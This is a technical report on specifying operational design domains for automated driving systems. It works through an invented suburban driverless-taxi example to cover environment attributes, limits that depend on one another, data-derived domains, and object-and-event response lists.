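# Operational design domains for safety-critical AI systems: specifying the environment, event responses, system behaviour and fault management

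## What an operational design domain is and why it is divided into four parts

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which the developers of an automated system intend it to work safely. The term comes from automated driving. A developer might restrict a vehicle to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, or allow a lorry to drive only by day on set roads between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives both examples. It is the vocabulary standard that most of the field uses, and is usually called J3016. Nobody claims that the system is safe outside the declared conditions, so either the system or a person has to notice when the vehicle has left them and bring it to safety.

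Many ODDs list little more than roads, speeds and weather. A fuller declaration has four parts: the operating environment; the objects and events the system must detect and respond to; the system's manoeuvres and operating modes; and its limitations, faults and responses to faults. Engineers arrived at this division while working out what they had to test, which explains why it is useful and, in part, why it is untidy.

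### Why a trained system needs declared limits

In conventional safety engineering, people write down what the software must do, design it accordingly, and trace each requirement to a test, which makes missing tests easy to see. Machine learning disrupts this process near the start. To recognise pedestrians, for example, engineers train a network on images of them instead of specifying what a pedestrian looks like, so any requirement exists only in the choice of images.

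*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, a 2019 paper by the safety engineers Koopman and Fratrik, starts from this gap. Without complete requirements to trace tests back to, validators must at least show that the training data and the tests cover every relevant operating condition. Nobody can list all those conditions for a car that may go wherever a human driver might. Developers therefore choose a subset of the situations a human driver could handle as the ODD, and they build and test for that subset. For each aspect of the ODD, they must ensure either that the system operates safely or that it can recognise when it has left the ODD and limit the harm.

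A training set may hold few pictures of cyclists in heavy rain at night, and an engineer cannot tell by inspecting the trained network how well it will detect them. The developer can gather more data and test, or can exclude heavy rain at night from the domain, in which case the vehicle needs a reliable way to detect that heavy rain has begun. Declaring the domain does not restore the missing requirements, but it gives testers something to measure coverage against. Even full coverage would not prove safety. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a developer could get every item on their own long lists right and still not have established it. When they presented the paper, they also stressed that validation takes far more than "geo-fencing"; even a small fenced district has darkness, roadworks and children in it.

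### The driving task and what happens when it cannot go on

An example makes the remaining vocabulary easier to follow. A company owns and maintains a fleet of driverless taxis that serve a suburban district, where the main road has a speed limit of 80 km/h (about 50 mph). Nobody sits ready to drive, and the passengers have no part in operating the vehicles. The service is invented but ordinary, and AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, wrote a lexicon for describing ODDs with this sort of fleet in mind.

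The taxi's computer takes over the dynamic driving task. SAE International divides this task into steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. Monitoring and responding are together called object and event detection and response (OEDR). Choosing destinations and departure times is not part of the task. If the company's dispatch software sends a taxi to the railway station, for example, the driving task covers only what the car does on the way. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

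SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human still does part of the driving and supervises the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while engaged. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system must respond when normal driving cannot continue. A Level 3 system depends on a person who is ready to take over. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. A Level 4 system must be able to handle the situation without human help. The taxi has to be at Level 4 because there is nobody on board to take over. A Level 5 system is not restricted to an ODD.

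A buyer or a regulator learns very little from a level alone. A car that parks itself in one designated garage can be at Level 4, and so can the taxi on its 80 km/h road. SAE International therefore pairs each level with an ODD and calls the pair a usage specification. In practice, people quote the level and leave out the ODD. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, report complaints that the middle levels are unclear and that J3016 contains too little about the environments, infrastructure and circumstances in which people use automation. Much of that missing information belongs in a detailed ODD.

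Safety engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that everyday English uses interchangeably. A fault is a defect or abnormal state, such as a bent bracket that leaves a camera pointing slightly to the left. An error is the wrong value or state that results inside the system, such as when the software places a pedestrian half a metre from where she is standing. A failure is the loss of the function, such as when the taxi does not give way to her. A fault can exist for months without causing an error, and a comparison with a second sensor may catch an error before it leads to a failure. For driving, SAE International treats any malfunction as a failure if it stops the system from reliably performing its share of the task on a sustained basis.

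A limitation is different from a fault. A camera that cannot detect a dark coat below a certain light level may be working properly. In that case, no repair will help, and a diagnostic routine that looks for broken parts will find none.

Fallback is the response when normal operation has to end. According to SAE International, this happens after a failure that affects driving or on ODD exit, when actual conditions stop matching the declared ones. At Level 3 the human user performs the fallback, either by driving on or by stopping the vehicle. At Level 4 the system performs it and aims to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the road shoulder, parks and summons help.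 Stopping in the lane can also count as a minimal risk condition. For the taxi, this would be much more dangerous on the main road at 80 km/h than on a residential street.

### From one definition to four dimensions

The ODD was not a central idea in the first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014). It described advanced automation as a system that does all the driving "during a given driving mode or trip", which left the conditions largely implicit. The US Department of Transportation's 2016 automated vehicles policy made them explicit by asking manufacturers to define and document an ODD for each highly automated system they tested on public roads, covering road types, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and other constraints. DGITM's *First principles for the definition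 of the ODD* (2022), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, quotes the policy and traces SAE International's later definition back to it.

SAE International's wording moved in the same direction. An older version, which the consultancy ACT Research still reproduces, gave only "driving modes" as an example of the conditions an ODD might contain. The current version lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. In 2017, between the two versions, the US road safety regulator NHTSA defined an ODD more briefly as where and when a system is designed to operate.

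A newer edition of J3016 is now circulating among regulators. The revision of its ISO counterpart began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. A UN working group on automated driving is due to discuss "SAE J3016-2026" in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The agenda lists only the title and doesn't indicate any change to the definition of the ODD, so the 2021 definition remains the one to use.

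A test engineer needs to know more than where and when a system may drive, and the four-part division came out of that need. NHTSA commissioned a study of how to test automated driving systems, and Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, began by surveying what companies were building or proposing. They found 24 concepts, grouped them into seven generic types and studied three closely: a Level 3 system for traffic jams, a Level 3 system for highways, and a Level 4 ride-hailing vehicle similar to the suburban taxi. For each, they drew up a baseline ODD, worked through normal driving to find the objects and events the system would meet, and mapped possible responses to them. They separately analysed how components could fail and with what effect.

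They then combined the results in a test matrix with four dimensions: manoeuvres, ODD elements, OEDR and behaviour in failure. Each dimension is a checklist, and a test scenario combines entries from all four. A tester examining a low-speed merge, for instance, must also choose the road and speed, the surrounding traffic and whether the vehicle has a fault.

A few months later, Koopman and Fratrik added detail to the four dimensions. They observed that official descriptions of an ODD named a handful of factors and then "other domain constraints". In their experience with autonomous vehicle projects, most of the work lay in those other constraints. Their lists include blue stop signs, temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation, funeral processions, street dining and steel bridge joints that a sensor may mistake for an obstacle. They also broadened two of the dimensions. Manoeuvres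 came to include modes in which the vehicle may hardly move, such as refuelling, a car wash or the validation of a software update. Behaviour in failure became fault management, which they split into limitations, faults and fault responses. Traditional functional safety is very useful for dealing with broken components, but it does not necessarily address gaps in the requirements, which can leave a trained system in a situation its designers never provided for even when all its components work.

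Koopman and Fratrik also require developers to account for every combination of one choice from each of the matrix's four parts, which they call a tuple. Developers must either place a combination outside the intended operation or make sure that the system handles it. They can't dismiss a combination as unlikely without a rigorous justification, because a large fleet often meets unlikely situations. If a taxi encounters some situation once in a million kilometres, a fleet of 500 taxis that each drive 200 km a day will encounter it about every ten days.

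| Part | Thorn and colleagues | Koopman and Fratrik | Examples for the suburban taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating environment | ODD elements | ODD | Residential streets and the 80 km/h main road; rain but no snow |
| Object and event detection and response | OEDR behavior | OEDR | A child between parked cars; a police officer directing traffic |
| System behaviour | Tactical maneuver behavior | Maneuvers | Joining the main road; driving empty to the next passenger |
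| Fault management | Failure mode behaviors | Fault management | Too little light for the cameras; a misaligned radar; leaving the main road to park |

Koopman and Fratrik chose these four parts because they matched existing terminology, and did not derive them from a theory of accidents. They admit in a footnote that the parts are coupled and that an independent set would be better.

They credit the four dimensions to report DOT HS 812 623, but their reference list mistakenly gives that number the authors and title of a study of medical conditions and driving performance. The US transport department's library record confirms that the number belongs to the test framework by Thorn and colleagues.

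### Two meanings of one term

Awkwardly, both sources in the table use "ODD" for only one of the four parts, the environment. Most standards follow this narrow meaning. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a way to specify an ODD by its attributes, and ISO began a separate document on behaviour in February 2026, according to DIN's *Road Vehicles* project notice. During UN negotiations, China proposed a footnote, reproduced in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, that would limit "ODD" to conditions external to the vehicle and require a different term for the full set of conditions. Sources still differ on what the narrow meaning covers, as Thorn and colleagues list objects as a category of the ODD, whereas Koopman and Fratrik put them under OEDR.

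The broad meaning covers all four parts. DGITM concedes that this meaning is logical but rejects it as impractical. If an ODD is the set of conditions in which a system operates safely, then in its "pure" form it should consist of all the hazard scenarios, and perhaps malfunctions, that the system can deal with without unacceptable harm. But developers would then have to analyse their scenarios in detail before they could state an ODD. Publishing a list of manageable hazards would also reveal what the sensors can and cannot recognise, which manufacturers guard closely.

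DGITM objects to listing hazards in the domain mainly because drivers could not predict when they would have to take over. Under French rules, a highly automated system is expected to respond to any traffic hazard within its domain without asking the driver to take over during a manoeuvre. If the domain listed hazards, the same car would be highly automated for some of them and partially automated for others. Although drivers can check whether they are on a motorway and whether it is snowing, they cannot be expected to know which shapes and speeds of pedestrian their car can handle.

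This argument is strong for a privately owned Level 3 car but much weaker for the taxi, which has no driver who could be surprised. The taxi's ODD is read by the engineers who test it, the company that dispatches it and the authority that approves it for road use, all of whom need to know about hazards and faults. DGITM also acknowledges that its separation is less clear than it looks. Visibility and traffic density stay in the narrow ODD, yet both matter largely because they affect which hazards arise and whether the system can detect them.

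As the objection shows, the broad meaning could tempt a developer to exclude an inconvenient event from the ODD and treat it as dealt with. But a police officer may step into the road and direct traffic whether or not the declaration mentions police officers. An exclusion is useful only if the taxi can avoid the situation, or recognise it and respond safely. With that condition, the broad meaning is more useful for a driverless system. From here on, this report uses "ODD" for the whole four-part declaration and "operating environment" for its first part. In most standards, "ODD" corresponds to the operating environment.

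The difference between the narrow and broad senses matters more because the term is also used outside engineering. It appears in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won formal approval in June 2026. Suppose the taxi is on the main road on a clear, dry afternoon and its forward radar has stopped working. The company reports that the car was inside its ODD throughout, which is true in the narrow sense because the road, light and weather all matched. An official who has the broad sense in mind will conclude that the developer had planned and tested for driving at 80 km/h without that radar. If the declaration covers the radar failure, for example by limiting the taxi to slower streets, the taxi has left its ODD by staying on the main road,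 even though nothing outside the car has changed.

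## Specifying the operating environment

To specify an operating environment, an engineer describes where the system will work, chooses the attributes that define that environment, and sets a measurable limit for each one. The engineer then states what is excluded and decides how to treat any condition the list leaves out. Most problems come from conditions that nobody thought to list and from limits that are safe individually but unsafe in combination.

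### Describing the place

ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development and testing, uses "operational domain" for the actual conditions in the world and "ODD" for the conditions the developers intend the system to handle. People often confuse the two. Snow falling on the suburb changes the operational domain but not the taxi's ODD.

ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for specifying an ODD by its attributes, adds two terms. The target operational domain is the conditions in which people will expect the system to work. The current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO and ASAM both use "ODD" in the narrow sense.

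The taxi's target domain is the suburb all year round, including its school, its railway station and perhaps ten days of snow. A city council could write that description in a call for tenders without knowing anything about the car. ISO's text is inconsistent about how the target domain relates to the ODD. In one passage the target domain is often larger than the ODD, and in another the ODD of any system working there should cover the whole target domain. The second passage makes more sense as a goal. If the taxi can't drive in snow, the target domain is larger than its ODD, and ISO then expects the developer to reduce the risk by other means. For example, the company could keep its taxis in the depot when snow is forecast.

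Koopman's web page *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) uses Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh to show how a geo-fence can include a hazardous road. The street is unofficially the steepest in the world. Its upper half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. It is less than four miles from downtown, so a developer who drew a four-mile circle around the city centre would include it, probably without noticing. In the suburb, somebody has to drive every street and note the gradients, surfaces, street lights and places where trees block satellite signals.

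### Choosing a list of attributes

It makes sense to start from a published taxonomy, a hierarchical list of attributes, because anyone who starts from a blank page will leave things out. Standards bodies call these lists "ODD taxonomies". Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to this name because the lists classify features of the world, such as road types and rainfall, which are the same whichever car is driving. An ODD is specific to one system and changes whenever its designers change the sensors. Two developers can therefore use the same taxonomy to specify quite different ODDs.

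Thorn and colleagues reviewed more than 50 sources, including press releases and test videos, and sorted the attributes they found into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits and traffic, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones such as school areas and tunnels. This detail was justified because researchers in California had earlier tried to divide areas of operation into rural, urban and freeway, and found these categories too broad to be useful.

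ISO divides the operating environment into three top-level groups. Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the surroundings, such as roads, junctions, bridges and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and communications. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The hierarchy grew out of PAS 1883, a British specification by Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has since rewritten it as a guide to applying the ISO standard.

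Koopman and Fratrik list eight groups of factors, covering terrain, weather, infrastructure, rules of engagement with other road users, differences between countries, communications, the quality of map data, and how often the system will meet each condition. These read more like questions for a design review than a classification, and they have no units or classes. The list also has no entry for the vehicle's speed range, which the other two taxonomies include.

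Three awkward conditions in the suburb show the differences. Drivers at a narrow bridge flash their headlights to let oncoming cars through, a local custom that isn't in any traffic law. Road crews sometimes move a lane overnight, so the previous day's map is wrong. The police set up a road check about twice a year.

| | Thorn and colleagues | ISO 34503 | Koopman and Fratrik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
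| Social norms | Regional entries for law, enforcement and liability, but none for custom | No heading | Listed beside traffic law and customary signalling |
| Freshness of maps | Maps listed, but not their age | No heading for maps | Listed with level of detail and temporary changes |
| Rare but included conditions | Listed like common ones | No heading for frequency | Expected frequency, with toll booths and police stops as examples |

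The gaps are understandable, since Thorn and colleagues worked from what developers had published, and a standards committee prefers measurable attributes. Khastgir notes that all attributes count as equally important, which leaves no way to distinguish daily rain from a twice-yearly police check. But the omitted conditions are the kind a developer is likely to overlook. Khastgir allows users to add attributes that don't conflict with the existing ones, so the taxi company can use ISO's hierarchy for structure and add the missing conditions from Koopman and Fratrik.

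Under Khastgir's rules, anyone who names a broad attribute has to comply with everything beneath it, even details the declaration doesn't mention, so a short entry can cover more than its author intended. If the company writes "roundabouts", it has claimed normal, compact, double, large and mini-roundabouts, with and without traffic lights. If the suburb has one mini-roundabout, the company should write "mini-roundabouts without traffic lights" and test that.

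Developers also have to explain their ODDs to people who weren't involved in the design. AVSC wrote its 2020 lexicon for this purpose, defining variables that manufacturers can use to describe their ODDs to public agencies and the general public. The sample checklist that Thorn and colleagues had filled in for a driverless ride-hailing service showed the need for this. They could establish that the service would run in central business districts and parking garages, but they found no information for most of the entries on zones and connectivity.

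### Turning "no heavy rain" into a limit

Thorn and colleagues report that about 22% of the more than 5.7 million vehicle crashes a year in the United States happen in bad weather or on wet, snowy or icy roads. If the company's first draft allows rain but "no heavy rain", the dispatcher, the test engineer and the official who approves the service will each interpret "heavy" differently.

Khastgir suggests classifying rain as light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h, heavy up to 50 mm/h, violent up to 100 mm/h and a cloudburst above that. On this scale, "no heavy rain" means at most 7.6 mm/h.

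That limit is still not usable, because rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres. Khastgir therefore requires the author to state the period and the area over which the figure applies. If a shower brings 36 mm/h for ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 6 mm/h, which is within the limit, even though the taxi drove for ten minutes through rain nearly five times as intense as the limit allows. A one-minute average would have exceeded the limit during the shower. Location matters too, because a gauge at the railway station may stay dry while a shower soaks the main road two kilometres away. A better version is "at most 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute, at every rain gauge in the district". This still doesn't specify how a moving taxi can tell that rain has passed the limit.

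The figure of 7.6 mm/h is the boundary of a weather class and is unrelated to the rate at which the taxi's cameras start to miss pedestrians. Khastgir notes that the effect of rain on a vehicle may also depend on drop size, so two showers with the same hourly rate can affect the sensors differently. His worked example, a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, used a limit of 10 mm/h, which falls in the "heavy" class. The taxi's limit has to come from tests of its own sensors and brakes, with some margin. Koopman and Fratrik advise paying special attention to attributes tied to equipment limits, such as the minimum light a camera needs.

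Other attributes need different kinds of measurement. For wind, Khastgir specifies both an average over several minutes and a three-second gust. He grades snow by how far a person can see through it, because meaningful snowfall rates are hard to define and measure. For fog, he warns that visibility normally refers to human eyesight, so it applies only to sensors that work at the same wavelengths as the eye. A fog limit in metres may suit the taxi's cameras but be of little help with its radar. He classes light above 2,000 lux as day, below 1 lux as night, and anything in between as low ambient light, which includes a well-lit street after dark.

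Limits can also disappear when somebody copies them from one format to another. The checklist for the London trial allowed snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only". The written version of the same specification allowed both without limiting their depth.

### Exclusions and anything unlisted

No list covers every condition, so the specification needs a default for those left out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, a 2025 paper on farm machinery, explains the two options in ASAM's OpenODD language: restrictive mode, which excludes anything unlisted, and permissive mode, which includes it.

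If nobody at the taxi company thought about hail, then in permissive mode the company has claimed that its taxis drive safely in hail without having tested them in it. In restrictive mode, hail is outside the declared environment, and the taxi should respond as it would to any other ODD exit. Restrictive mode is the better default for a car with no driver, but every forgotten but harmless condition becomes a reason to stop the service until somebody adds it to the list.

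The company should still name the exclusions it can foresee. If the specification lists "no ice on the road", engineers know that they need a way to recognise ice, whereas a default rule does not identify any particular condition to look for. Thorn and colleagues describe draft rules in California that went further, requiring manufacturers to name common conditions in which their vehicles could not drive reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice and construction zones, and to certify that automated driving would not work in them.

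Neither mode helps with an attribute that is missing from the taxonomy. ASAM therefore distinguishes the completeness of a declaration from the completeness of its taxonomy. An author can complete a declaration by including or excluding every attribute in the taxonomy, but the taxonomy itself can never be complete. If it has no attribute for the age of a map, the author cannot set a limit on map age, and a six-week-old map will not put a taxi outside the specification.

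### Limits that depend on one another

Shakeri's formalisation shows what such a specification amounts to mathematically. Each attribute A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ has a data type, which is the set of values it can take: a list of road types, true or false, or a real number. If D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ are those sets, the operational domain is every possible combination of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "rain ≤ 7.6 mm/h", or negates such a comparison. At a given time and place each attribute has a value, so each statement is true or false. The specification is a finite collection of statements, and the ODD is the part of the operational domain in which all of them are true. The ODD may contain infinitely many combinations of attribute values, which is why Shakeri insists on distinguishing it from its specification.

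His example is a system that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, and at up to 60 km/h. He writes the speed condition in symbols as "speed < 60 km/h", which excludes a car doing exactly 60 km/h even though the wording allows it. The difference hardly matters on the road, but it matters in testing because engineers choose test speeds at exactly such boundaries.

A larger difficulty is that when each statement limits a single attribute and all of them must hold, the permitted region is always a box. With rain on one axis and speed on the other, the region is a rectangle that includes the corner where the taxi drives at its top speed in the heaviest permitted rain. Adding light as a third axis creates a corner that combines top speed, the heaviest permitted rain and the lowest permitted light.

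An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the taxi takes half a second to react, then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers while reacting plus v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), it needs 46 metres to stop on the dry road and 73 metres on the wet one. Suppose tests also show how far away the taxi can reliably detect a pedestrian in dark clothing.

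| Conditions | Detection distance | Stopping distance from 80 km/h | Can it stop in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, daylight | 100 m | 46 m | Yes |
| Rain, daylight | 85 m | 73 m | Yes |
| Dry, after dark | 60 m | 46 m | Yes |
| Rain, after dark | 50 m | 73 m | No |

An engineer who starts from a dry day and changes one condition at a time will see the taxi pass in rain and in the dark. The resulting specification allows rain, darkness and 80 km/h. It therefore also allows the combination in the last row, where the taxi needs 23 metres more than it has. This combination isn't rare, because rain clouds darken the afternoon, so rain and poor light coincide more often than their separate frequencies would suggest.

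The company could tighten the limits until even the worst combination of conditions is safe, but then the taxi would have to crawl along the main road on a sunny afternoon. A conditional limit works better, such as driving at no more than 50 km/h when it is raining and the light is poor. At that speed the taxi stops within 31 metres on a wet road, and it can see the pedestrian from 50 metres away. Khastgir gives a similar example of a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. He also points out that a checklist is easy to fill in but may miss such dependencies, which written rules can express. ISO's format also allows conditional entries, alongside inclusions and exclusions.

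How well conditional limits work depends on how well the engineers know which attributes interact. Thorn and colleagues report that heavy rain slows free-flowing traffic on US freeways by 6 to 17%, and that low visibility makes drivers' speeds vary more. So the weather also changes how the cars around the taxi behave, an effect the table above leaves out.

### A specification for the taxi

With these points settled, the company can write a first version. All the numbers are illustrative, and the company would have to replace them with its own test results.

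| Attribute | Inside the declared environment | Named exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Streets | Residential streets and the main road, where surveyed | Private drives, level crossings |
| Surface | Asphalt, dry or wet | Standing water, ice, snow, gravel |
| Taxi's speed | Up to 30 km/h on residential streets, 80 km/h on the main road | Higher speeds, even to keep up with traffic |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at every gauge in the district | Hail, freezing rain |
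| Snowfall | None | Any amount |
| Fog and smoke | Optical range of at least 200 m | Anything denser |
| Light | At least 5 lux at the road surface | Streets whose lights have failed |
| Wind | Ten-minute average up to 13.8 m/s, gusts up to 20 m/s | Storm warnings for the district |
| Connections | Satellite positioning and a mobile link to the operations centre | Loss of either |
| Map | Street survey under 90 days old, roadworks data under 24 hours old | Streets with unreported roadworks |
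| Local customs | Giving way by headlight at the narrow bridge | Stewards' signals on carnival day |
| Rare but included | Police road checks, about twice a year | None |

The specification also limits the taxi to 50 km/h when there is any rain and the light is below 2,000 lux. Anything the table does not mention is outside the declared environment.

Khastgir rightly includes the taxi's own speed as an attribute of the vehicle, because a limit on rain or light means little unless the reader knows how fast the taxi is going. Speed is still an awkward fit in a description of the taxi's surroundings. The manoeuvres the taxi performs at those speeds belong under system behaviour.

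The exclusions also differ in how much control the company has over them. It can keep its taxis off level crossings by leaving the crossings out of the route planner, but when a street light fails above a taxi, the company has to rely on the taxi to detect the failure.

A table like this is fine for a meeting, but software can't reliably check thousands of test scenarios against it. ASAM developed OpenODD to support such automated checks, and ASAM (2025) released the current version, 1.0.0, as a free download on 3 April 2025. It provides a common data model for taxonomies and rules that include or exclude conditions. Users can write the rules in YAML (a plain-text data format), in spreadsheets or in the language ASAM already uses for test scenarios, and convert between these formats. The same model covers the operational, target and current domains, so a developer can compare the conditions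 the taxi is specified to handle with those in the suburb.

ASAM's concept paper for the language lists what engineers wanted it to do. A test engineer wants to know whether a specification contradicts itself and whether a scenario falls inside it. A data scientist with two versions of a specification wants to know which scenarios the new one adds or removes. An infrastructure operator wants to warn vehicles away from routes likely to exceed the vehicles' limits.

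Tools for such checks are appearing. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a program that translates a YAML specification and a description of current conditions into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, can then check them. With the taxi's rules in this form, a solver could find that 80 km/h at dusk in light rain breaks the conditional limit, or that two rules leave no permitted speed on some street. The developers list full alignment with the latest OpenODD format as future work. A solver also cannot determine whether 7.6 mm/h was the right number to specify.

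### Deriving the environment from data

Experts can miss interactions, and some systems have too many to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the operating conditions from data recorded during operation. The method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. For the taxi, one point might be rain at 3 mm/h, light at 400 lux and a speed of 48 km/h.

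The algorithm starts with records that people have labelled as inside or outside the domain. It sets some of the inside records aside for calibration, removes near-duplicates from the rest and keeps the remaining points as anchors. It places a bell-shaped function around each anchor, equal to 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 with distance. The function is wide for anchors with close neighbours, to bridge the gaps between them, and narrow for isolated anchors, so that a single odd record can't add a large area to the domain.

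For any new condition x, the method combines the values αᵢ(x) of all N bells into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and all the others are too far away to matter, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If a record labelled "outside" scores too high, the algorithm repeatedly narrows the bell that contributes most until the score drops below a set maximum. Finally, it uses the records it set aside to choose a cut-off. If the developer accepts that 10% of inside conditions may be wrongly excluded, the algorithm picks a cut-off that stays within that limit as long as future records resemble past ones.

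The region can have dents, holes and separate islands, so it can leave out the dangerous corner of a box. Christensen and colleagues compared it with the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the points. On two artificial domains, one shaped like a banana and the other like two separate blobs, their region's overlap with the true one was 0.775 and 0.855, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.338 and 0.488 for the hull. Several established statistical methods perform much better than the hull, and in the two-dimensional tests the new method came close to the best of them but did not clearly beat it. Its main advantage over them is that the same data always produce the same region, whatever order the records arrive in, which helps a certifier reproduce the result.

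The realistic test used two early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. The team built the domains from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states and tested a million further conditions on each. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But at the cut-off for a 10% budget, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The records did not cover large parts of the domain, and without data there are no grounds for the method to include them.

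In another experiment, the team removed a whole region from the vertical system's domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the held-out points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% when it had records from the region as examples of what to exclude.

The method therefore errs on the side of caution, which is preferable for safety, but its performance in higher dimensions is less reassuring. On a sparsely sampled artificial domain with five attributes, the overlap at a fixed cut-off never exceeded 0.029 with the standard rule for setting the bells' width, though another setting reached 0.591. The taxi's table has twelve rows, several of which, such as local customs, have no natural numerical scale. Christensen and colleagues also have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change after development.

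The deepest weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the region shows where data are dense, and dense data do not make a condition safe. Suppose forty taxis are on the main road one evening in a shower of 12 mm/h, and all get home without incident. If the company labels those trips as inside the domain, the method will include similar conditions, even though no pedestrian happened to step out. The police road check may never have occurred during data collection, in which case it will be missing from the region.

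An expert can include the road check and exclude the 12 mm/h shower without having seen either, by reasoning from the law and the stopping distances, but may never notice that nearly all the fleet's driving in rain took place at midday. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a way to support expert specification, especially where expertise is scarce. For the taxi, it would work best as an audit, in which the company writes its table first and then compares it with the region derived from its logs. If the table allows 80 km/h in daytime rain and the logs contain hardly any such trips, the engineers need to test that combination or lower the limit. If the logs contain trips that the table forbids, the company needs to find out why the taxis made them.

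## Listing objects and events and choosing the responses

The environment in the taxi company's specification includes a school, a narrow bridge and, about twice a year, a police road check. The taxi will meet particular people and things at each, so the company must next specify object and event detection and response (OEDR), the monitoring and responding part of the driving task. The company lists the objects the taxi will meet, the events they can cause, and the responses the taxi can make.

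### From a street to a list of events

An object is a thing, such as a cyclist, and an event is an interaction with it, such as the cyclist crossing the road ahead. Thorn and colleagues identified objects and events by working through ordinary drives in each vehicle's baseline environment. For their ride-hailing vehicle, they listed eleven events involving other motor vehicles, including braking ahead, cutting in and parking, and six involving cyclists.

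A narrower environment shortens the list of objects and events that a system must handle. In one example, a vendor whose traffic-jam system works only on limited-access highways leaves pedestrians and cyclists off its list, while a rival whose system also works on city streets includes them. Leaving out pedestrians is risky even on a highway, because drivers get out when their cars break down.

In the suburb, the school adds children, crossing guards and school buses to the list. The police check adds officers, cones and hand signals. The narrow bridge adds an event, an oncoming driver flashing headlights, but no new object. The company can drop railway signals because its route planner keeps the taxis off level crossings. It has excluded carnival stewards' signals but must keep the stewards on the list, because the taxi has to recognise a steward to tell that it has reached a limit. The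 company can't copy the published list unchanged, because the baseline for the ride-hailing vehicle assumed clear, dry weather and no driving after dusk.

Thorn and colleagues ranked events for testing by how often they happen and how much harm a wrong response could cause. They drew partly on US crash statistics, in which the most common type is running into a stopped vehicle, with 792,000 crashes, a fifth of the total. The two pedestrian categories together account for 3,000, because the table covers only crashes between two vehicles. A company that based its priorities on this table would do very little testing around pedestrians, such as outside a school.

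They then generalised the events into 19 behaviours. Seven concern ordinary traffic, such as following a vehicle or responding when the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary object. Others cover emergency vehicles, school buses, pedestrians, cyclists, animals and obstacles in the lane. Five concern rules that may change along the route: speed limits, variable signs, access restrictions, work zones and safety officials. The last is detecting that the vehicle is crossing the boundary of its ODD.

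### What the taxi may do about each event

Thorn and colleagues listed twelve possible responses: follow the vehicle ahead, accelerate, decelerate, stop, yield, change lane, pass, turn, shift within the lane, shift outside it, pull over and park, and move to a minimal risk condition. A good response is stable, keeps a safe distance from everything nearby and follows the rules and etiquette of the road as far as possible. They matched each event with the responses that might suit it. These rows come from their tables for the ride-hailing vehicle.

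| Event | Permitted responses |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing | Yield, decelerate, stop |
| Debris lying in the lane | Decelerate, stop, change lane, pass, shift within or outside the lane |
| School bus stopped in the lane with its lights active | Yield, stop |
| Work zone | Decelerate, yield, change lane, shift within or outside the lane |
| Person directing traffic by hand | Depends on the scenario; any of the twelve may be right |
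| Vehicle outside its ODD | Move to a minimal risk condition |

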